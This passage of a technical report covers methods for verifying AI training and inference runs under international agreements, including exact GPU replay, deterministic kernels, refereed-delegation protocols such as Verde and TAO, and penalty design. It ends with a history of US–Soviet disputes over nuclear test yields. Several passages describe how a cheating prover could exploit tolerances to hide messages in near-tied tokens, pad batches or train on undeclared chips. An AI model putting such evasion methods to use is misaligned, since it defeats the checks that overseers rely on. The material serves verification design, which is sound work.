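The exception is *atomic* addition, in which different parts of a chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. That order can change from run to run, and no log records it. Cankaya found atomic additions only in certain code for models quantized to whole-number formats. One quantized model's results varied with one piece of code but not with another. An agreement could therefore ban code that uses atomic addition, which would stop a prover from choosing irreproducible software and then blaming every mismatch on it.

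### Replaying without the same chip

A verifier may be unable to obtain the prover's type of chip, or may distrust its maker. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of A100, L40, L40S and H100 chips on an ordinary processor. On blocks of a model with 4 billion parameters, it matched the chips exactly in nearly every test. For an H100 with a short input, over a third of the values in one stage were wrong because NVIDIA's software had switched to proprietary code that the program did not cover. The program does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, and Cankaya notes that most leading models are of this type.

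Badash and colleagues separately reproduced the results of matrix multiplication on three generations of NVIDIA chips, with no mismatches in 100,000 random tests on small matrices. Their method is slow, taking 41–53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. An A100 at peak speed would take less than half a millisecond.

The verifier can keep the cost down by checking a random sample. If a share p of the prover's records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among k samples is

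1 − (1 − p)^k.

If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there are in total. Cankaya calculates that replaying 3,200 typical exchanges a day with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes about three large server processors at ordinary speed, and at least ten times as many if they must imitate the chip's rounding. That estimate looks optimistic next to Badash and colleagues' simulator, which would need about 16,000 M4 Pro processors for the same daily sample. However, these processors are much smaller than the ones Cankaya assumes, and nobody has yet optimized the simulator. Keeping a few trusted chips of each declared type would be far cheaper.

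### Fixing the order of addition

The operator can also make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. A test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26, though Thinking Machines had not put much effort into speed. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the widely used inference programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted the approach. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) extends the idea to different chips and reports identical results for one type of model layer on three generations of chips.

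Training is harder to reproduce than inference because some of the code for the backward pass uses atomic additions. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) used deterministic code to fine-tune (further train) existing models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, then replayed 2,100 training steps from saved checkpoints on matching hardware, and every step matched exactly. In a separate simulation, 15,000 honest records produced no false alarms. In a test with planted violations, the prover reported that one step had changed the model by zero, but the replay gave 0.085, so the verifier rejected the record without any dispute over tolerances. Training steps took 13–77% longer with this method, with the largest slowdowns on long texts.

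*OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small language model whose entire initial training anyone can replay, step by step, on NVIDIA chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors. The model's matrix multiplications ran several times slower than standard ones. Partly for that reason, its developers trained it on a tenth as much text as a comparable model, and it performs worse. A leading developer would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks voluntarily.

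### The case against any tolerance

Cankaya considers a prover that cheats only when it expects to escape detection. A tolerance gives such a prover a set of deviations that it can blame on rounding. It might hide messages in the choice between nearly equal tokens, or slip undeclared work into a batch. Statistical tests can limit how much it hides but cannot eliminate it. Badash and colleagues similarly object to methods that treat rounding differences as negligible, because nobody has shown that they stay negligible when someone exploits them deliberately. Xia and colleagues add that small accepted changes can accumulate from step to step during training.

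Cankaya's measurements suggest what a tolerance can miss. In one set of tests, an H100 replayed an A100's work, and Cankaya compared the effect of a wrongly declared setting with the ordinary difference between the two chips. Declaring the wrong quantization method produced a difference 21–27 times as large as the ordinary one, which a verifier would easily detect despite the tolerance. Declaring the wrong batch size produced a difference about as large as the ordinary one, so a verifier comparing different chips could not detect extra requests in a batch.

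Exact comparison catches more of these cases but still misses some. With long prompts, changing the batch size often left the results exactly the same. Code that fixes the order of addition removes the effect of batch size, which makes replay easier but also removes the evidence that a batch was larger than declared. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require software whose rounding depends on the properties the verifier wants to check.

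Karvonen and colleagues agree that exact comparison is simple when the model, software and chip are all fixed. They object that real services use several types of chip, custom code and different inference programs, and that customers may want to compare companies with no implementation in common. Cankaya's results weaken this objection, because exact replay still works if the prover records the variation. But a customer of a public service usually cannot see those records or demand them, so a statistical test is the customer's only practical choice.

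An agreement can require a state that signs it to keep logs and declare its software. Exact replay seems the better basis in that case, at least for inference on NVIDIA chips, where most of the evidence comes from. It would require the prover to show the verifier any custom code, which developers may resist. A clerical mistake can also look like a false declaration, since one wrong software version in the log can cause a mismatch. The parties could let the prover correct its log and try again. This would add little risk of accepting a false declaration, because a wrong description of the setup is very unlikely to reproduce millions of values by chance. A prover that needs many corrections would still need to explain them.

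### False alarms at a thousand checks a day

At a 1% false alarm rate, a verifier that makes 1,000 independent checks a day on an honest prover will raise about ten false alarms a day. It would go a full day without one only about once in 60 years. If each false alarm led to a formal accusation, the procedure would collapse within weeks, or both sides would learn to ignore it.

Most alarms would be false even if the prover cheated occasionally. If one check in 1,000 involves a violation and the test catches 90% of violations, the verifier gets an average of 0.9 real alarms and ten false ones a day, so about 8% of its alarms are real.

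Running a second test only on flagged cases reduces false alarms to one every ten days and adds only about ten tests a day, if the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's. About 89% of the cases that fail both tests are then real violations. But a violation now has to fail both tests to be caught, so the verifier catches 81% of violations instead of 90%. Using more tokens in the second test would recover some of that loss.

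| Procedure | False alarms a year | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 3,650 | 90% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 37 | 81% |
| Two tests, half of the false alarms from a lasting cause | 1,840 | 81% |

The last row shows what happens if the errors are not independent. Suppose half of the false alarms come from a type of chip that the verifier left out of its calibration. These cases will also fail the second test, leaving about five false alarms a day. Repeating the first test on the same output helps even less, because running the same computation on the same machine will normally give the same score. The second test needs to use either a different method or new outputs from the prover.

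Exact replay would make a good second test. The verifier could screen a thousand outputs a day with a statistical test, then use the prover's logs to replay only the ten or so that the test flags. An exact match would clear a flagged output. The screening could miss small deviations, so the verifier should also replay a random sample of unflagged outputs. If a replay does not match, the parties still have to work out which of them computed wrongly. Systems such as Verde do this by finding the first step at which the two runs differ.

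## Finding the step where two computations diverge

When a verifier's re-run doesn't match the prover's record, the prover can reply that the verifier made the mistake. *Refereed delegation* lets a third party, the *referee*, settle the dispute without re-running the whole computation, which would take as many chips as the original. If the two parties start from the same state and finish with different results, there must be a first step at which they diverged. They agree on the state just before that step, so the referee, which can be an agency or a program, only has to redo that step to see whose version is wrong.

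Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, built a system on this principle for customers who rent computing power from servers they do not trust. The customer can find the correct answer as long as one server is honest, whereas a majority vote would need most of them to be. The prototype, Quin, handled Windows programs and ran on commercial cloud servers. A longer paper, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives a protocol for any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the computation's length. If each round halves the disputed stretch, a million steps take 20 rounds and two million take 21.

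Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, trace the theory behind this method to 1988 work by Feige and others on a weak verifier that questions two competing provers. They say one of the later protocols is now in commercial use.

The search would fail if a party could change its claimed intermediate states partway through, so each party gives the referee *commitments*, which are hashes of those states. If a party later presents a different state, its hash won't match the commitment, and the referee will notice.

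### Narrowing the dispute to one training step

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to AI. The referee knows the model's design, its initial parameters and the training data, but lacks the computing power to train the model. The two parties, here a prover and a verifier, have each trained the model and got different results.

The parties could each hash the model after every training step, but this is slow for large models. For a model with 8 billion parameters, hashing the parameters and the optimizer state (running averages that guide training) took around 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. So the parties save a limited number of checkpoints and add more closely spaced ones only where their results disagree.

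Suppose the training has 8,000 steps, the parties use 20 checkpoints per round, and the prover departed from the declared procedure at step 5,287.

| Round | Steps each party re-runs | Spacing of hashes | Last match | First mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 400 steps | 5,200 | 5,600 |
| 2 | 400 | 20 steps | 5,280 | 5,300 |
| 3 | 20 | 1 step | 5,286 | 5,287 |

In three rounds, the referee has compared at most 60 hashes from each party, which is less than four kilobytes in total. Halving the disputed stretch each time would have taken 13 rounds. Each party has re-run 420 steps, or 5.25% of the training. With N checkpoints per round, the share is at most

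1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1),

which is about 5.3% for N = 20 and 1.0% for N = 100. Arun and colleagues give these as under 6% and under 1.1%.

A party can restart only from a state it has saved, so saving more checkpoints reduces re-running but takes more storage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 20 copies of the parameters take a few hundred gigabytes and 100 copies take a few terabytes. Saving the optimizer's records as well triples these amounts.

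The hypothetical 30-day run described earlier has 180 billion parameters stored in 32 bits. Saving 20 full checkpoints would take about 43 terabytes, and a dispute would occupy the 10,000 chips for up to a day and a half. Saving 100 would take about 216 terabytes and shorten that to up to about seven hours. The disks cost much less than the chip time, so a prover that expects disputes should save many checkpoints.

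### Narrowing it to one operation

A single training step is still too much for a weak referee to check, since the checkpoint alone can be many gigabytes. So Verde splits the step into *operators*, such as matrix multiplications, and arranges them in a fixed order. The parties run the disputed step again and hash a record of each operator. The record lists what the operator does, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs.

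A toy model shows how the referee uses these records. The model multiplies its input by its one parameter, currently 2. For the input 3, its output should be 5.

| Operator | Verifier | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the parameter by the input, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Subtract the correct answer, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiply the error by the input to get the gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Subtract a tenth of the gradient from the parameter | 1.7 | 1.8 |

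The parties first differ at the third operator. The referee multiplies 1 by 3, gets 3, and rules against the prover. The prover's last line is correct if the gradient is 2, so a referee who checked only the final operator would have found no error.

The prover might invent a new set of operator records at this stage. The referee can detect this because the hash each party gave for a checkpoint in the first phase is the root of a *Merkle tree*, built by hashing the operator records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. The referee recomputes the root from the new records and rejects them if it does not match the earlier hash.

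The referee's next step depends on how the two records differ. If they show different operators or connections, the referee compares them with the model's design. If they show different inputs, the referee traces the input back to its source. If the input came from the starting checkpoint, each party has to supply the chain of hashes linking that input to the root, which only the honest party can do. If it came from an earlier operator, the referee looks up that operator's output, which both parties have already agreed on.

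The referee has to calculate something only when the inputs match and the outputs differ. Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operator takes about a hundredth of the computation and data transfer needed to check the whole step. The largest operators can be split further, into pieces that need a few dozen megabytes of memory.

### The cost of exact agreement

Verde requires two honest runs to agree to the last bit. Otherwise the search would stop at the first rounding difference, and the referee could rule against an honest party. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps, a library of operators that always add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, the chip can work on many entries of the result at once, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another.

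On an A100 chip with 40 GB of memory, RepOps added 58% to the time for inference and 67% to the time for training with a Llama model of about a billion parameters. The overhead was much higher on the T4, an older and smaller chip, at 218% for inference and 374% for training. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a larger A100, the overhead was 98% for inference and 126% for fine-tuning. If two parties each run the computation with a 60% overhead, together they use about 3.2 times the chip time of one ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs, which need no second party, take at least 10,000 times as much compute as the computation itself.

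These figures probably understate the overhead for a leading developer. The tests used 32-bit numbers and a single chip per run, while developers train on thousands of chips and mostly in 16 bits or fewer. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, point out that fixing the order of addition is not enough to make results match at low precision, because chips from different manufacturers round intermediate results differently. *OPEN-1B* describes a complete training run that used RepOps throughout, with a published hash for every step and a checkpoint saved every 100 steps, the records a Verde referee would need. Rhyner and colleagues put the running time of this approach at 5.2–6.8 times that of ordinary 16-bit training.

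CertiSum instead relies on adding numbers without any rounding, so that the order makes no difference. With 4-bit inputs, a chip can usually do this because the products are so short that their sum fits within the 24 significant bits of a 32-bit number. In one training test, this held for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. The software checks whether it can guarantee an exact result and uses a slower, exact method where it cannot.

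AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical results for 200 training steps of an 8-billion-parameter model. Changing how the work was divided among the AMD chips did not affect the results. At the larger input sizes tested, training steps took 12–61% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training but were still faster than in 16-bit training. The identical results are the most promising evidence so far for parties that use different chips, although both manufacturers are American and 200 steps is a small fraction of a full run.

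Parties that can use the same type of chip may not need any of these libraries for inference, since Cankaya found that unmodified software usually gives identical results on identical setups. The referee would then have to reproduce one operator exactly as that chip computes it. Badash and colleagues' simulator could do this for matrix multiplications. It is far too slow to check whole workloads, but fast enough for a single disputed multiplication.

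### Searching with a tolerance

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the search but drops the requirement for exact agreement. A *proposer* runs the model and posts hashes of the input and output. Anyone with comparable computing power can rerun it as a *challenger*. A coordinator keeps the records and enforces deadlines. If nobody objects within a fixed *challenge window*, the result becomes final and the proposer gets paid.

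A search through inexact results needs a rule for which differences count. Otherwise, two honest parties could disagree about where the error began. TAO uses two kinds of tolerance, both set separately for each operator.

The *theoretical bound* is the largest error that rounding could cause. For a sum with k additions, the worst case is about

k × u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + …),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, or 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. This assumes that every rounding error pushes the same way. If the errors are independent and average zero, most of them cancel, and about 4√k can replace k with at least 99.93% confidence. For 4,096 additions, that makes the bound 16 times tighter.

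Yao and colleagues set the *empirical threshold* by running each model on 50 inputs and four types of NVIDIA chip, and recording how much the chips' results differed at every operator. They took the largest differences between any two chips and multiplied them by three as a safety margin. The threshold covers the whole distribution of differences, so a result can fail because its typical error is too large, even if no single number is far off. For the language models tested, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

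In a dispute, the proposer divides the model's operators into consecutive slices and posts hashes of each slice's inputs and outputs. The challenger re-runs the slices and picks the first one whose output differs from the proposer's by more than the empirical thresholds. They repeat the process within that slice until one operator remains. With two slices per round, a dispute over Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took 13 rounds. For BERT-large, a smaller and older language model, increasing the number of slices per round from two to 12 reduced the number of rounds from about 11 to about three. During the Qwen3-8B search, the challenger did between about half and all of the computation needed to run the model once.

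At the last operator, the challenger first compares the proposer's result with the theoretical bound. If the result is outside the bound, the challenger can demand a proof that it is inside, and a proposer that cannot supply the proof loses without a vote. If the result is inside the bound but still suspicious, a committee runs the operator and votes on whether the result meets the stricter empirical threshold.

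Tests of whether a cheating proposer could change a model's answer without exceeding the tolerance show why the second option is needed. No attempt succeeded under the empirical thresholds, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. The theoretical bounds, which require no trust in a committee, gave weaker protection. Up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded under the tighter version of these bounds, which assumes independent errors. Under true worst-case bounds, the success rate reached 12.6% on Qwen3-8B and 58.6% on BERT-large.

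In normal operation, the settings that TAO needs added 0.3% to Qwen3-8B's response time. The tests again used 32-bit numbers, so a service running at lower precision would need its own calibration. No honest run caused a false dispute in tests on 1,000 inputs, but that result is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or three false disputes a day for a verifier that makes 1,000 checks a day. Yao and colleagues also expect new chips or software to cause some harmless disputes until somebody recalibrates the thresholds. They suggest a list of approved setups, but that would bring back the argument over which setups count as honest.

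When words are nearly tied, as in the answers about Feynman's birthplace, TAO can use a rule fixed in advance, such as choosing the first alphabetically. But Yao and colleagues tested only whether a proposer could change the model's answer, so their results don't address Cankaya's worry about hidden messages.

### Deposits and penalties

To discourage cheating, TAO requires the proposer and the challenger to each put down a deposit, and whoever loses the dispute forfeits some of it. A party that misses a deadline loses the round, so stalling does not help. Users' fees fund random audits, which supplement the voluntary challenges.

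The penalty has to outweigh what a proposer saves by cheating. If honest work costs C and a cheaper substitute costs C′, the penalty S has to satisfy

S > (C − C′) / (d − e),

where d is the chance of catching a cheat and e is the chance of wrongly penalizing an honest proposer. Suppose the honest computation costs $100,000, the substitute costs $40,000 and checks catch 5% of cheats. With no false penalties, S must be more than $1.2 million, twelve times the cost of the honest work. If 1% of honest proposers are wrongly penalized, it rises to $1.5 million. An honest proposer then expects to lose $15,000 per job to mistakes, which its fee has to cover.

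The challenger gets a share of the penalty if it wins and loses its deposit if it is wrong. This rewards exposing real cheating and discourages frivolous accusations.

*EigenAI* (2026) combines a challenge window and penalties with exact comparison. Anyone can ask a few randomly chosen machines for a cheap re-run, which carries no penalty, or file a formal challenge. In a formal challenge, a committee re-runs the whole request in secure hardware and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. Each member's chance of being selected depends on how much money they have deposited.

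### When the parties are rival states

Verde's guarantee requires only one honest party, and rivalry makes this condition easier to meet because two hostile governments are unlikely to cooperate in hiding each other's violations. The procedure also protects the prover against a lying verifier. If a rival state invents a mismatch, the search will lead to an operator that the rival computed wrongly. Anyone with the operator's inputs can repeat the referee's last calculation, so the parties do not have to trust the referee's result.

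Canetti and colleagues argue in *Refereed Learning* that such protocols often seem to work even when the two parties simply pursue opposite interests. Their evidence includes a commercial system that rewards truthful parties. But states may respond to different incentives, and a government might rather lose a dispute than reveal how its best model works.

"Honest" here also means "correct". Suppose the prover cheated at step 5,287, but the verifier's re-run contains an innocent mistake at step 3,000. The first difference is then at step 3,000, where the verifier is wrong, so the referee rules for the prover and accepts a false result. An agreement should therefore let a party correct an error and restart the search, rather than treat the first ruling as clearing the prover. If both sides make the same mistake, for instance because they use the same faulty software, they will agree and no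 dispute will arise. Arun and colleagues warn of such related faults when parties share a data center.

Secrecy limits the use of this method because the second party needs the entire model and, for training, the data as well. Yao and colleagues therefore limit TAO to models that are public or that authorized verifiers may run. A government would not hand its leading model to a rival, so the re-run would probably have to happen in a secure facility that both sides control. To save computing power, the verifier could re-run only a random sample of the stretches between checkpoints and call in the referee when one does not match.

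The referee sees much less, but what it sees may still be sensitive. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar search for two servers that disagree about a model's output. The servers must reveal the parameters and activations that feed into the disputed calculation. For a matrix multiplication, these can include a whole block of the model's parameters, and a 16,000 by 16,000 block has 256 million. If the search continues down to a single number in the result, the referee needs only one row of one matrix and one column of the other, which together contain 16,000 parameters and 16,000 activations. A rival with access to the referee's records could start false disputes to collect more, so the parties would need to limit the number of disputes a state may lose.

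TAO's committee vote is harder to use between states because it needs an honest majority. If 30% of a large pool of candidates would vote dishonestly, a random committee of seven has a dishonest majority about 13% of the time, and a committee of 21 about 3% of the time. Larger committees help only if most of the pool is honest. Government-appointed experts may vote with their countries' allies, and if one bloc supplies 60% of the pool, enlarging the committee makes that bloc more likely to win. Weighting selection by deposits, as EigenAI does, would favor the richest states. Exact comparison needs no vote because the last step has one correct answer, which is a strong reason for states to accept its higher running cost.

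**Penalties and deadlines.** A $1.2 million penalty can deter a company that would cheat to save $60,000, but a state that expects a decisive military or economic advantage from a forbidden training run may value the run more than any deposit it would agree to put down. A final deadline for challenges is also a problem, because a whistleblower may come forward years after it has passed. The hashes are small enough to keep forever, but finding the diverging step quickly also requires the saved checkpoints. Once the prover deletes those, the parties have to repeat the training from the beginning.

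### Disputes that a search cannot settle

A referee can establish that the prover's result for a declared computation is wrong, but the ruling doesn't show why. Either a faulty chip or a deliberate change to the training can produce a wrong gradient at step 5,287.

A prover can pass every check on its declared training while it trains a forbidden model on other chips. The secret run has no commitments and no declared starting state, so the verifier has nothing to search. According to *Refereed Learning* (Canetti et al.), known protocols for refereed delegation are meant for fully specified, deterministic computations whose inputs the verifier can read. Finding the secret run requires compute accounting, and exact checks make that accounting more reliable by confirming the declared work.

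The method also doesn't work for disagreements between physical instruments. If one power meter shows 10 megawatts and another shows 11, there is no shared sequence of steps to search, and nobody can measure the same moment again.

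## Disputed nuclear tests: Soviet yields and the 1979 flash

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can reweigh nuclear material, but nobody can repeat a nuclear explosion to settle an argument about its size. A government that doubts a rival's account of a test has only the records made at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union argued over such records from 1976 to 1990.

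Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From the end of March 1976, it limited underground weapons tests to a *yield* (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty until 1990, but both said they would observe it.

The treaty's yield limit had little to do with what instruments could measure. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a member of the Soviet delegation recalls leaving the number to the two leaders and expecting them to choose 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine write in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, but the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150.

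### From seismic waves to kilotons

The United States monitored Soviet tests mainly with seismic stations outside the Soviet Union. The stations recorded *P waves*, compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. Analysts corrected the size of the waves for distance, took the logarithm and averaged the results from many stations. This gave the test's magnitude, m, on a scale where one unit means waves ten times as large. They then converted magnitude to yield, Y, with a formula of the form

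m = a + b log Y,

where a and b come from earlier explosions of known yield. The official US values were secret, but Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a formula for large tests in Nevada. It is log Y = 1.25m − 4.95, or equivalently m = 3.96 + 0.80 log Y. A test of 150 kilotons in Nevada therefore has a magnitude of 5.70.

Small errors in magnitude cause large errors in estimated yield because the magnitude scale is logarithmic. An error of Δ multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(1.25Δ), so an error of 0.1 raises it by a third.

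The formula worked in Nevada but overstated yields at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the difference to geology. The rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock beneath the Kazakh site is old and cold, so it transmits the waves well. An explosion there therefore looks bigger than the same explosion in Nevada, whichever station records it.

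The United States had seen this effect on its own territory. In 1965, it exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Analysts can remove the bias by subtracting a correction from the magnitude, but they have to know how large the correction should be. Evernden and Marsh put the bias at 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet Union's Arctic test site, and at 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. In 1977, the US government adopted a correction of 0.2. The table applies Evernden and Marsh's Nevada formula to a test of exactly 150 kilotons.

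| True bias | Estimate with no correction | Estimate with a correction of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 410 kilotons | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 550 kilotons | 310 kilotons |

If the bias was 0.45, the official method made a test at the legal limit look twice as large as the treaty allowed.

### The correction of 1977

When the treaty's limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring center began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaints. In 1977, the center's scientific reviewers all agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction. Van der Vink and Paine report that the reviewers recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data supported, because they wanted to be fairly sure they did not underestimate Soviet yields.

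A verifier may reasonably want a safety margin, but the reviewers mistakenly built theirs into the calibration. This raised every yield estimate, and later officials treated the raised estimates as evidence of cheating. The reviewers could instead have estimated each yield using the most likely bias, then applied the margin as a guard band when deciding whether to make an accusation. Both governments would then have seen the estimated yield separately from the safety margin.

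The size of the correction also changed how Soviet testing history looked. The largest tests in Kazakhstan had magnitudes of about 5.8 for about two years after the limit took effect, and about 6.2 after that. With a correction of 0.2, the Nevada formula gives a rise from about 110 to 350 kilotons, which looks like the start of a series of violations. With a correction of 0.45, it gives a rise from about 55 to 175 kilotons, which looks more like a country moving up to the limit.

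Those who suspected cheating assumed that the Soviet Union had tested up to the limit from the beginning, so that any later increase had to be a breach. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions other explanations. Tests at the Kazakh site had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests there from Novaya Zemlya.

The US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations during the 1980s. In June 1988, a congressional committee asked the director of the US arms control agency to explain the reasoning. The director replied that the United States considered violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. But poor measurements leave compliance uncertain without making a violation more probable.

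### Checks that avoided the bias

Seismologists could test the correction against *surface waves*, which travel along the Earth's outer layers and largely bypass the hot rock beneath Nevada. Evernden and Marsh found that, for 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada formula for P waves gave yields three to four times as high as surface waves did. Correcting for a bias of about 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk. P-wave travel times, which also depend on rock temperature, led to the same figure.

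Evernden and Marsh also compared test yields with US intelligence estimates, which put new Soviet warheads at 300–600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 gave yields of 600–800 kilotons for five large tests at Novaya Zemlya before 1976, which matched no known warhead. A correction of 0.35 gave 400–500 kilotons. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the waves because it depends on the Soviet Union having tested these warheads at full power and on the intelligence estimates being right.

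Even with a magnitude correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated that the five largest recent tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The random error in that average was only 5–10 kilotons, so it could not easily explain the excess. Either the tests exceeded the limit, or the calibration was still slightly wrong. A remaining error of 0.05 in magnitude would account for the difference. Evernden and Marsh expected such seismological details to be the explanation, and added that the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

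The Office of Technology Assessment published calculations by other seismologists, who used a different formula and a bias of 0.35. They estimated that the six largest Kazakh tests between 1976 and 1986 averaged 150 kilotons. The seismologists thus agreed that the official correction was too small, but their estimates differed by about a sixth.

The Office of Technology Assessment looked at the overall pattern of tests rather than at individual ones. About ten of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974, depending on the method, had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same method put about as many US tests above it. All the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded the limit, so the study found the Soviet record consistent with compliance. Statisticians at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, had reached a similar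 conclusion. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among supporters of a test ban, because the laboratory had no obvious reason to defend the Soviet Union.

### What a factor of two meant

Much of the argument in Congress was about random error. Officials described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings would fall between half and twice the true yield. In 1987, a Defense Department witness testified that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have, "with 95 percent probability", a yield as high as 300 or as low as 75.

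The 95% refers to the whole range, so a test of twice the legal size would usually not pass. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would give a reading of 150 or less was about one in 40, and the chance of this happening in three such tests in a row was about one in 64,000. These figures assume that the errors are independent. A bias that lowered every reading would invalidate them, but the known bias raised the readings. A government planning to cheat also had to consider that a 300-kiloton test was as likely to read 600 or more as 150 or less.

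Random error did create a serious problem for an honest government. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if a country conducted 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, there was a 92% chance that at least one would be measured at 225 kilotons or more.

Analysts could reduce the random error by combining different kinds of wave. If each of n independent methods is accurate to within a factor K, their combination is accurate to within

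F = e^(ln K / √n).

If two independent methods each measure yield to within a factor of two, combining them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and adding a third such method reduces it to 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that combined methods could already measure the yields of large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6, and that calibrating the Soviet test site would correct the remaining bias and reduce this to 1.3.

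These factors determine how wide a guard band has to be. To be 97.5% sure that a single test exceeded 150 kilotons, the verifier needs a reading of 300 kilotons if the method is accurate to a factor of two, but only 195 if it is accurate to a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that a reading of about 180–190 kilotons would indicate a likely violation. That threshold fits the accuracy of measurements at a calibrated test site, not the factor of two that officials were quoting.

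### The rule on slight breaches

The two governments had agreed on a tolerance rule early on, but for a different kind of uncertainty. Weapon designers cannot predict a new device's exact yield, so a test planned for 140 kilotons might produce 155. An understanding that the US government sent to the Senate with the treaty in July 1976 therefore allows each side "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year without counting them as violations. Such breaches would still be "a cause for concern", and either side could ask for consultations.

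The rule let the two governments discuss an awkward result without accusing each other of bad faith. It also limited how often a country could use the excuse. But it did not define "slight". It also concerned the true yield, which neither side could measure exactly in the other's tests. If the United States estimated a Soviet test at 230 kilotons, the rule gave no way to tell whether this was a slight breach, a serious one or a measurement error.

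The treaty's original protocol included a remedy for the bias. The two sides were to exchange yields and other data for two tests from each geologically distinct testing area, so that each could calibrate its formula. But this exchange depended on ratification, and the Senate hesitated to ratify because of doubts about measuring Soviet yields. The two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

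Even then, the United States would have had to trust the yields the Soviet Union declared, because the protocol provided no independent check. A false figure would have distorted the calibration, so many experts questioned the value of the exchange.

### Measuring at the test site

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields on site with a method called CORRTEX. Workers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, about ten meters from the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. A more powerful explosion produces a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield if they know how the surrounding rock responds to the shock.

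Officials called this a "direct" measurement and put its accuracy at a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, objects that it is no more direct than seismology. Both methods measure a signal that has passed through rock, and both can be biased.

The method was also sensitive to details that the testing country controlled. Van der Vink and Paine report that, for a test near 150 kilotons, a one-meter error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depended on which part of the data the analyst used. For a 62-kiloton US test in granite, using 4.5 milliseconds of data gave an average of 110 kilotons, while a slightly narrower window gave 60. Analysts knew which window to use from earlier tests in similar rock. The claimed accuracy came from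 only four experiments in Nevada, so applying it to Kazakhstan involved the same kind of assumption that had misled the seismologists.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988, the two governments agreed to compare their methods on the same explosions. Each would conduct one test of 100–150 kilotons and let the other's scientists measure it on site with hydrodynamic and seismic instruments. Hydrodynamic methods, such as CORRTEX, track the shock wave while the rock still behaves like a fluid. According to the Reagan Library (1988), the aim was to make it easier to agree on verification measures for the treaty.

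The first test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. An official told the Los Angeles Times (*Nevada A-Blast Set*) that the Nevada test cost $25 million and had no other purpose. An inaccurate hole for the cable could have ruined the measurement, so the Soviet hosts let the Americans bring their own rig to drill it to US specifications.

The governments kept the official data secret, but the press published some of the results.

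| Test | On-site estimates | Seismic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | 155 and 163 kilotons (two CORRTEX cables) | 140 kilotons (Soviet stations) |
| Semipalatinsk | 115 kilotons (US team) and 122 kilotons (Soviet team) | 113 kilotons (US seismologists) |

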